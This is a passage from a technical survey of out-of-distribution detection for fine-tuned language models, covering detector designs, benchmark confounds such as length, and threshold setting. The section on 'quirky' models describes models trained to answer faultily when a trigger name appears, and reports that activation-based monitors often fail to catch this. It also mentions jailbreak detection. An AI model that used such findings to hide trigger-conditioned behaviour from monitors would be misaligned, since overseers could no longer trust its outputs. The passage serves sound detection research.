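3. Widen the box in each dimension by Δ times the cluster's standard deviation.
4. Refuse a new question if its vector lies outside every box.

If a cluster ranges from 2 to 5 in one dimension with a standard deviation of 0.8, then Δ = 1 widens the range to 1.2 through 5.8. The developer chooses Δ so that the boxes accept 95% of held-out ID questions.

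A tight box may reject a familiar question if a user words it differently. Wu and colleagues therefore had another language model paraphrase the training questions and added a penalty on the distance between the short vectors of each question and its paraphrase. The table shows the percentage of questions each detector refused, which should be low in the first column and high in the others.

| Detector | Paraphrased ID | Anatomy | Biology | Nutrition | Law | Computer science |
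|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, no penalty (Δ = 1) | 9% | 22% | 34% | 39% | 55% | 54% |
| Mahalanobis, no penalty | 6% | 24% | 52% | 35% | 81% | 97% |
| Boxes, with penalty | 3% | 55% | 58% | 91% | 95% | 84% |
| Mahalanobis, with penalty | 7% | 25% | 49% | 35% | 96% | 77% |

The boxes worked well only with the paraphrase penalty. Without it, they did worse than Mahalanobis distance in four of the five OOD subjects, even though they refused slightly more paraphrases. With it, they did much better on anatomy and nutrition, but the differences on law were too small to matter with only 100 questions per subject.

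Wu and colleagues argue that several boxes can follow the data more closely than the single ellipsoid of their Mahalanobis baseline. But a Mahalanobis detector can also use one mean per cluster, and they did not test that version. Boxes also have a drawback: they do not capture how dimensions vary together. If two values always rise and fall together in the training questions, a box still accepts a question with one high value and one low.

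The evidence comes from one small model, one fine-tuning dataset and few random seeds. But the method takes little compute to run, and a developer can see which dimensions put a question outside a box.

### Transitions between sparse-autoencoder features

A company may want a general model to answer only questions about its own business. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* describes a detector for off-topic questions that leaves the model unchanged. The detector uses sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

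The experiments used Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, together with existing autoencoders that have about 16,000 features per layer. The detector processes each text in these steps:

1. Convert every token's activations at each layer into features, and average the features over the tokens.
2. Remove features that are active on a large share of all text.
3. Keep the ten strongest remaining features at each layer.
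4. Look up how often ID texts with feature i at one layer also have feature j at the next.
5. Average the log-probabilities of all such pairs. A low average suggests an unfamiliar text.

The probability of a transition from i to j is

p(j | i) = (C_ij + α) / (N_i + αF),

where C_ij counts the ID texts with both features, N_i is the sum of these counts over all j, F is the number of features and α is a small constant. Suppose feature i occurs in 100 ID texts, so that N_i is 1,000, and feature j follows in 80 of them. With α = 0.01 and 16,000 features, the log-probability is −2.7. For a pair that never occurs, it is −11.7.

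The table compares the AUROC of this score with that of the likelihood ratio, which requires a fine-tuned copy of the model. The AG News figures are averages over four runs, each with one news topic as ID and the others as OOD.

| ID and OOD data | Transitions, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, IMDB | 0.917 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.995 |
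| AG News topics | 0.920 | 0.765 | 0.853 | 0.753 |
| ROSTD | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| SNIPS | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| CLINC150 | 0.739 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.849 |

Transitions were clearly better on AG News and worse elsewhere. The likelihood ratio also did better on all the other far-OOD datasets. The paper attributes the weak result on CLINC150 to its 150 narrow intents, many of which activate the same broad features. The larger model did better on CLINC150 but worse on AG News, ROSTD and SNIPS, so increasing model size does not reliably improve detection.

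Connections between layers seem to add information. In a simpler version that only checked which features or pairs had occurred in in-distribution texts, average AUROC was 0.84 for single features and 0.92 for pairs in adjacent layers. Longer chains did not improve it further.

Researchers can also use the features to inspect errors. When business news was the ID topic, the detector accepted "Intel Posts Higher Profit, Sales" with high confidence, although AG News labels it as science and technology. Many such errors reflect real overlap between topics.

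The feature descriptions are less useful as explanations. For an article about business messaging software, they included superconductivity. The paper also selects the least expected transitions in each accepted text, although the expected ones made the text look familiar.

### Treating harmful prompts as unfamiliar

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to safety by modelling acceptable prompts and flagging everything else. It computes embeddings of about 40,000 harmless instructions with three sentence encoders, describes each prompt by its position among its neighbours, and fits a density model to these descriptions. The detector doesn't use the generative model's activations, so it works with any model.

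On OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, the detector flagged 95% of the harmful texts and 2% of the harmless instructions. It performed much worse on some sets of adversarial prompts and on XSTest, where its AUROC was 0.58 or 0.68 depending on the density model.

Part of the success on OffensEval may come from style, because social media posts differ from instructions whether or not they are offensive. A harmful request written as an ordinary instruction is harder to detect this way.

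### Unusual behaviour in familiar text

A fine-tuned model can also behave unusually on text that looks ordinary. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on users' questions, and it learns to answer some of them with a crude rule of thumb. These questions are in-distribution, so an ideal OOD detector should accept them even though the answers are unreliable. Conversely, a model may process an unfamiliar recipe normally and summarise it well.

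In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether a model's internal activations can reveal a change in its behaviour. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and sentiment.

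Most detectors learned only from easy questions with Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with other names, both Alice-like and Bob-like. A good detector had to accept the hard Alice questions even though they differed from its reference data. It also had to flag the Bob questions, although fine-tuning had included prompts of that kind.

The Mahalanobis score on activations achieved an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. Results varied far more between tasks than between models. The table gives the average over all detectors and the best single result.

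| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked on every task and model. Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the hemisphere task, so its result there is not evidence against the detectors. But it did learn to do so for city populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did little better than guessing on average.

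More elaborate detectors rarely helped. Scores based on sparse-autoencoder features had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis score across tasks and layers. Estimating how much each attention head affected the answer sometimes worked where activation-based detection failed, but simply combining the two methods did not improve the results.

It is also unclear what the successful detectors responded to. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the task that used only the names Alice and Bob, which suggests that the detectors partly relied on the name. They also worked about equally well when the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer, so they were not simply detecting mistakes.

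EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, describes the Llama results in more detail in a project update. Every detector did poorly on the non-arithmetic tasks. Llama's behaviour differed less between the two kinds of name than Mistral's did, but the difference was still clear on some of these tasks.

Detection was closely related to the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts, relative to their overall spread, and this distance was smaller in Llama. The finding is of limited use to developers because they would need labelled examples of the unusual behaviour to measure the distance. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

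## How detection performance is tested and what the figures leave out

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the same frozen model detected almost all OOD texts on one benchmark and missed most of them on another. An AUROC or FPR95 score therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers chose the OOD texts.

### Three ways to build a test set

No dataset contains a fair sample of everything a user might send, so researchers build OOD test sets from existing data. Chen and colleagues distinguish three constructions:

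- **Pairing unrelated datasets.** A classifier of film reviews receives questions or photo captions. Topic, style and task all change, which makes this far OOD.
- **Holding out classes.** The developer fine-tunes on some classes of a dataset and uses the others as OOD. This is a semantic shift, and the background stays much the same.
- **Changing the domain but keeping the labels.** A toxicity classifier trained on tweets receives Wikipedia comments. This is a background shift.

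Some datasets also include OOD inputs that annotators wrote or labelled. Lang and colleagues list CLINC150, ROSTD and STAR. In STAR's multi-turn dialogues, turns marked "ambiguous" count as OOD alongside those marked "out_of_scope", although an ambiguous request may belong to a known intent.

The table describes the datasets that appear most often in tests of fine-tuned models. The average lengths, in tokens, come from Chen and colleagues.

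| Dataset | Texts | Length | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Forum posts on 20 topics | 289 | Far OOD, or held-out topics |
| SST-2 | Snippets of film reviews | 19 | Far OOD and background shift |
| IMDB | Full film reviews | 230 | Far OOD and background shift |
| CLINC150 | Requests with 150 intents, plus 1,200 that fit none | 8 | Near OOD with many narrow classes |
| ROSTD | Requests with 12 intents, plus several thousand that fit none | 7 | Near OOD with few classes |
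| NewsCategory | HuffPost articles in 41 categories | 30 | Near OOD with held-out topics |

Researchers can't use SST-2 or IMDB to test how a detector handles new classes, because each has only two labels and holding one out would leave nothing to classify. CLINC150 and ROSTD allow this test, but their requests are so short that results may not carry over to articles or emails.

A test set can also cover several distances at once. Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, describe a library that trains text classifiers automatically. They test its detectors on a four-step scale, following *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023):

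1. Close OOD inputs come from held-out classes in the same broad category as some ID classes. This step requires a dataset whose labels form a hierarchy.
2. Mid OOD inputs come from held-out classes in other broad categories of the same dataset.
3. Far OOD inputs come from a dataset in another domain, such as general assistant requests for a banking classifier.
4. Very far OOD inputs are random letters arranged to look like words.

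The scale has separate steps for close and mid OOD, which are usually grouped together as "near OOD". However, the library's main results combine all the available steps in equal numbers, so a good score on gibberish can make up for a poor one on close OOD.

### Length as a shortcut

Length alone would separate most IMDB reviews from SST-2 snippets, and it may help separate other pairs of datasets. The next table lists the average lengths in Chen and colleagues' benchmarks alongside the FPR95 of a frozen RoBERTa-base with the Mahalanobis score.

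| Shift | ID data (length) | OOD data (length) | FPR95, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | SST-2 (19) | IMDB (230) | 0.0% |
| Background | IMDB (230) | SST-2 (19) | 1.5% |
| Background | Twitter (17) | Jigsaw (68) | 44.4% |
| Background | Jigsaw (68) | Twitter (17) | 73.7% |
| Semantic | NewsCategory (30) | unseen topics (29) | 90.1% |
| Semantic | AG News (23) | unseen topics (21) | 87.6% |
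| Semantic | ROSTD (7) | unknown intents (7) | 31.3% |
| Semantic | CLINC150 (8) | unknown intents (9) | 73.3% |

In every background shift, the texts in one dataset are on average at least four times as long as those in the other, whereas in every semantic shift the average lengths are nearly equal. The benchmark therefore cannot separate the effect of the type of shift from the effect of length, and part of the frozen model's advantage on background shift may come from its ability to use length. It also uses other cues, since it did fairly well on ROSTD, where the average lengths are equal.

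Differences in text length may also make far-OOD detection easier. With 20 Newsgroups as ID, the frozen model's FPR95 was 0.01%, but the posts averaged 289 tokens, while the averages for the OOD datasets ranged from 10 to 48. With SST-2 as ID and mostly the same OOD datasets, FPR95 was 36%. Long ID posts may also have helped Zhang and colleagues' likelihood ratio, but length cannot explain the whole result, because it did very well on IMDB too, where the reviews are nearly as long as the posts.

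A fairer test of background shift would pair datasets whose texts are similar in length. Arora and colleagues come close by pairing IMDB with Yelp, which both contain full reviews. They scored texts by perplexity under a fine-tuned GPT-2. AUROC was 97% to 99% on the four sentiment pairs that included SST-2, but only 78% and 87% on the two pairs of IMDB and Yelp, one in each direction.

Vocabulary is another shortcut. Arora and colleagues trained a logistic regression on word counts to tell ID from OOD texts, using labelled examples of both. Its AUROC was at least 96.7% on each of their twelve background shifts, but only 72% on unseen NewsCategory topics, where maximum softmax probability reached 79%. Unlike length, vocabulary is often a legitimate sign of a new domain, but a near-perfect result from word counts shows that the ID and OOD datasets are easy to tell apart.

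### Baselines and matching for length

A length-only baseline shows how much of a result length could explain. One simple version is

S_len(x) = −| log n(x) − m |,

where n(x) is the number of tokens and m is the average of log n over the ID training texts. If m corresponds to 230 tokens, a 200-token review scores −0.14 and a 19-token snippet scores −2.49. The absolute value matters because a developer does not know in advance whether unfamiliar texts will be shorter or longer.

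Published length baselines seem to be rare. *Wat zei je?* (2020) includes one for a translation model, with Dutch sentences as the OOD inputs. When sentences were withheld in order of length, the remaining translations were worse than when sentences were withheld at random. This is evidence that length did not explain the paper's own uncertainty score. But the baseline sorted in only one direction, and because that order did worse than random, the reverse order might have done better.

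Matching is a stronger check than a baseline. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) sorted texts into bins by token length and drew equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each bin that contained both. The detectors used the internal activations of Qwen3-0.6B. The table gives their AUROC before and after matching for spam messages and for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training).

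| Detector | Spam, raw | Spam, matched | Jailbreaks, raw | Jailbreaks, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H (spread and drift of activations) | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| CED-1C (distances to reference texts) | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
| Input-TV (variation between layers) | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Trajectory radius (distance of layer-to-layer features) | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

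The detector that performed best on the raw spam data performed worst after the data were matched for length. Input-TV improved after matching, so differences in length can obscure a useful signal as well as produce a misleading one.

Matching left only 30% of the spam data for the trajectory detector, and those texts may differ from the discarded ones in more than length. The first three detectors are Saghir's adaptations of methods designed for other settings, so their drops in performance are weak evidence about the original methods. A developer should report performance before and after matching, along with the share of texts kept.

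### A familiar class with an OOD label

A test can also go wrong because the inputs labelled OOD are not OOD. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of business documents. The OOD class was memos, but the model had been trained to recognise memos, and the detector's reference data included them.

The detector switches off random sets of attention heads, records how the embedding changes, and applies Mahalanobis distance to 77 measurements of the change. To correct the test, Balachandran used a leave-class-out protocol, which meant deleting all memos from the training data, fine-tuning the model again, and fitting the detector without them. The table gives the average AUROC over five seeds.

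| Method | Memos in training | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head-masking detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance on embeddings | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| k-NN on embeddings | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Classifier trained to tell memos from the rest | 1.000 | 0.985 |

If memos were typical of the reference data, AUROC should be about 0.5. It can fall lower when the mislabelled class lies closer to the centre of the reference data than other classes do, because the detector then gives it lower out-of-distribution scores.

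The last row suggests a way to identify suspect test sets. A model trained on memos separates them from other documents so well that a simple classifier with access to the labels can pick them out almost perfectly, but a detector fitted to data that include memos cannot. Balachandran therefore flags a test set as suspect if the classifier's AUROC is at least 0.95 while the better of Mahalanobis distance and k-NN stays below 0.65. When a new class is merely hard to detect, the classifier's AUROC tends to fall below 0.95. When Balachandran held out the Macintosh hardware group from 20 Newsgroups, the detectors reached only 0.51 to 0.60, and the classifier reached only 0.88.

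In a controlled test on image models, the rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. A second check was more reliable. Balachandran removed the suspect class from the detector's reference data and refitted the detector without retraining the model. The better detector's AUROC rose from between 0.25 and 0.78 with the leak to between 0.81 and 1.00 in all 20 cases.

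Balachandran then audited 24 standard pairs of image datasets. The rule flagged only one, CIFAR-100 as ID with CIFAR-10 as OOD, which was a false alarm on a hard pair. That low false alarm rate is reassuring, but the audit gives little evidence of how common leaks are, because pairing separate datasets does not normally put OOD data into the reference set. The mistake is more likely when researchers hold out classes from one dataset, as many text benchmarks do.

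A smaller audit covered 12 text and document settings. None of the 11 clean settings triggered the rule, but the original memo leak triggered it on only two of five seeds when the rule used ordinary embeddings. If the training labels are available, comparing them with the list of OOD classes takes less work and is more certain.

Balachandran also retracted an earlier claim that the gap between the classifier and the detectors grows as OOD data get closer to the ID data. The earlier analysis had used a detection score to measure closeness. With an independent measure, the correlation shrank from −0.79 to −0.04. Any benchmark that sorts datasets into near and far by how well detectors do on them risks the same circularity.

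### New classes that share most features with familiar ones

In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) argue that a detector trained without labels can fail completely when ID and OOD inputs share most of their features. Suppose customer messages vary independently in product and purpose, and the labels are purposes, such as "question" and "complaint". If the training task can be solved from the product alone, an embedding with only the information required for the task will encode the product but not the purpose. Messages with a new purpose, such as legal threats, mention the same mix of products, so their embeddings have the same distribution as those of familiar messages. Any score computed from these embeddings has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

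Yang and colleagues model the input as two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, where the training task depends on x₁ and the labels depend on x₂. They prove that the smallest embedding z sufficient for the task has I(x₂; z) = 0, so it contains no information about x₂. Choosing different in-distribution classes does not help, because restricting x₂ leaves the distribution of x₁ unchanged.

A test called adjacent OOD detection holds out a random quarter of the classes in one dataset and repeats this three times. The data were images of facial expressions, car models and dishes. The table shows AUROC.

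| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, MSP | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| Contrastive training without labels, Mahalanobis | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Training to predict image rotation, Mahalanobis | 46.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| CLIP-based detector, best variant for cars and food | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

The label-free methods mostly performed close to chance. The labelled classifier did better, but its FPR95 was still 81% to 89%. The CLIP-based detector did well on cars and food, probably because its pretraining captions often include the names of car models and dishes.

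The theorem strictly applies only when the task and the labels are independent and training discards everything the task does not need. Language models are unlikely to meet either condition, since predicting words in a request requires some information about its purpose. Barkley and colleagues, for example, used frozen Qwen3 models to detect unknown CLINC150 intents fairly well without labels. The theorem is therefore a better reason to test held-out classes than to expect label-free detectors to fail on text.

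Arora and colleagues ran a harder text test on IMDB reviews that crowd workers had edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. The AUROC was 53.5% for detection by perplexity and 63.7% by maximum softmax probability. The edited reviews are still either positive or negative, though, so they don't form a new class.

A distance score can rank inputs backwards even when the embedding contains the difference between them. On tweets labelled for hate speech, Saghir's features gave an AUROC of 0.644 with a classifier trained on labelled examples, but 0.444 with distance from the ordinary tweets. The hateful tweets were centred farther from the reference but clustered more tightly. For a one-dimensional example, suppose ID values have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and OOD values have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The average squared distance from 0 is 4 for the ID values and 1² +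 1² = 2 for the OOD values, so the OOD inputs look more familiar.

Reversing the sign of the score would raise AUROC from 0.444 to 0.556, but the developer would need OOD labels to know that the sign was wrong. Saghir used separate labelled data to choose the sign for four tasks, and average AUROC rose from 0.575 to 0.625, but a detector built this way no longer uses only ID data.

### What AUROC hides when OOD inputs are rare

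Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of ID inputs. It flags 90 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

Benchmarks contain a far larger share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs than the 1% a deployed model might receive. The CLINC150 test set has 4,500 in-distribution (ID) requests and 1,000 OOD ones. On that test set, a detector that catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs would be right in 80% of its flags. If only 1% of inputs were OOD, it would be right in about 15% of them. For half its flags to be right at that base rate, it could wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of ID inputs.

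AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it gives no warning of this. It also averages over all thresholds, including many that no developer would use. Consider two detectors that both have an AUROC of 0.925:

- Detector A gives low scores to 90% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs, and within this group the two kinds are evenly mixed.
- Detector B scores half of the OOD inputs below every ID input. The other half are evenly mixed with the lowest-scoring 30% of ID inputs.

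Tightening detector A's threshold produces fewer flags, but still only about 15% of them are right. At a strict threshold, detector B produces 50 flags, all of them right. A has the better FPR95, at 10% against 42% for B, but B is more useful if reviewing a flag is expensive.

AUPR, which Lang and colleagues describe as the metric for severely imbalanced data, reflects no base rate other than the test set's. If researchers use all the test texts, OOD inputs make up 7% of the data when IMDB is ID and SST-2 is OOD, and 93% when the datasets are swapped, so AUPR values from the two tests are not comparable.

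The F1 scores for OpenAutoNLU probably reflect the same effect. Its test sets contain about as many OOD inputs as one large ID class has examples. Without OOD training data, its OOD F1 was 0.76 on SNIPS, which has seven intents, and 0.43 on Banking77, which has 77. A detector that caught 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flagged 5% of ID inputs would score about 0.80 with seven equally sized ID classes and 0.31 with 77, even though it separates OOD from ID inputs equally well in both cases.

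### Setting the threshold without OOD data

To control the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags, the developer needs only held-out ID inputs that neither the model nor the detector has used. The acceptable share, α, depends on how many flagged inputs staff can review. If they can review 200 of 10,000 inputs, α must be below 2%. With n held-out inputs, the developer sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

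With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, k is 50. A new ID input from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 50/1,001, just under 5%. This is an average over possible held-out samples. The true rate for any one threshold typically differs from the average by about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 held-out inputs and about 2 points with 100.

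OpenAutoNLU instead tunes its threshold with artificial gibberish, which may be too easy to reject. Suppose nearly all film reviews have a Mahalanobis score above −900, a recipe scores −1,200 and random letters score below −5,000. A threshold of −3,000 would accept nearly all the reviews and reject the random letters, but it would also accept the recipe. The test set's very far group also consists of gibberish, so that part of the test uses the same kind of input as the tuning.

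Developers cannot estimate how many OOD inputs the detector will miss from ID data alone. They can estimate this after deployment by checking a random sample of accepted inputs, but the sample has to be large when OOD inputs are rare. In the earlier example, the detector accepts 9,415 inputs, of which 10 are OOD, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about one OOD input.

### Whether to flag background shift

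A classifier may still label inputs correctly under a background shift. Chen and colleagues argue for rejecting such inputs anyway when mistakes are costly, because accuracy tends to fall significantly. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, the change in accuracy varied widely. A model fine-tuned on SST-2 was 93.8% accurate on SST-2 and 92.0% on IMDB. One fine-tuned on Yelp fell from 98.2% on Yelp to 88.9% on SST-2. One fine-tuned on RTE did better on SNLI (82.0%) than on its own test data (75.1%).

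Rejecting 100 IMDB reviews would prevent 8 errors and discard 92 correct answers. This is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 11 times as harmful as losing a correct answer. For the model fine-tuned on SNLI, which was 67.5% accurate on RTE, an error would need to be more than about twice as harmful. The calculation doesn't use the detector's AUROC on these pairs.

A more useful measure is the error rate on accepted inputs, reported with the share of inputs accepted. Suppose nine-tenths of the inputs come from SST-2 and the rest from IMDB. Rejecting every IMDB review would lower the error rate only from 6.4% to 6.2%. For a model fine-tuned on SNLI, with the same split between SNLI and RTE inputs, rejecting every RTE input would lower it from 12.2% to 9.9%.

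Developers can measure accuracy only on shifts for which they have labels, so high accuracy on IMDB does not guarantee high accuracy on the next unfamiliar source. Averages can also hide failures on particular groups. Arora and colleagues cite a BERT-based toxicity classifier whose accuracy was 34.2% lower on the worst-served demographic group than on average. A detector sensitive to background features could send comments involving such groups to a human moderator, but they warn that someone could also use it to single out those groups.

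For most systems, a sensible compromise is to log inputs that suggest a background shift and label a sample of them before deciding whether to refuse such inputs. In safety-critical uses, it is easier to defend refusing them first and measuring afterwards.

### What a test should report

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm classifiers, recommends testing on held-out data from the same source, on at least one other dataset, and with length controlled. A test of OOD detection needs a few additions:

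1. **Separate results for several kinds of shift.** These should include held-out classes, an unrelated dataset, and a background shift between texts of similar length. For held-out classes, researchers should repeat the test with different random choices of class.
2. **Two simple baselines.** One is the same score on the frozen pretrained model, which shows whether fine-tuning or a new training loss helped. The other is length alone. If length reaches an AUROC of 0.95, a detector's 0.97 is weak evidence that it recognises unfamiliar content.
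3. **Accuracy on the ID task.** AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 all ignore it, so a training method could improve them while making the classifier worse. For background shifts, the report should add accuracy on the shifted inputs and on those the detector accepts.
4. **Several seeds, with the spread.** In Balachandran's leaked test, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.31 to 0.72 over five seeds. A single run could have looked like either a failure or a modest success.
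5. **No tuning on the test OOD data.** This covers the layer, the penalty weight, the direction of the score and the threshold. Researchers who need OOD examples during development should take them from sources that do not appear in the test, and say that they used them.
6. **The number of flags at a realistic base rate.** A reader can then see how many ID inputs the system would refuse for each OOD input it catches.
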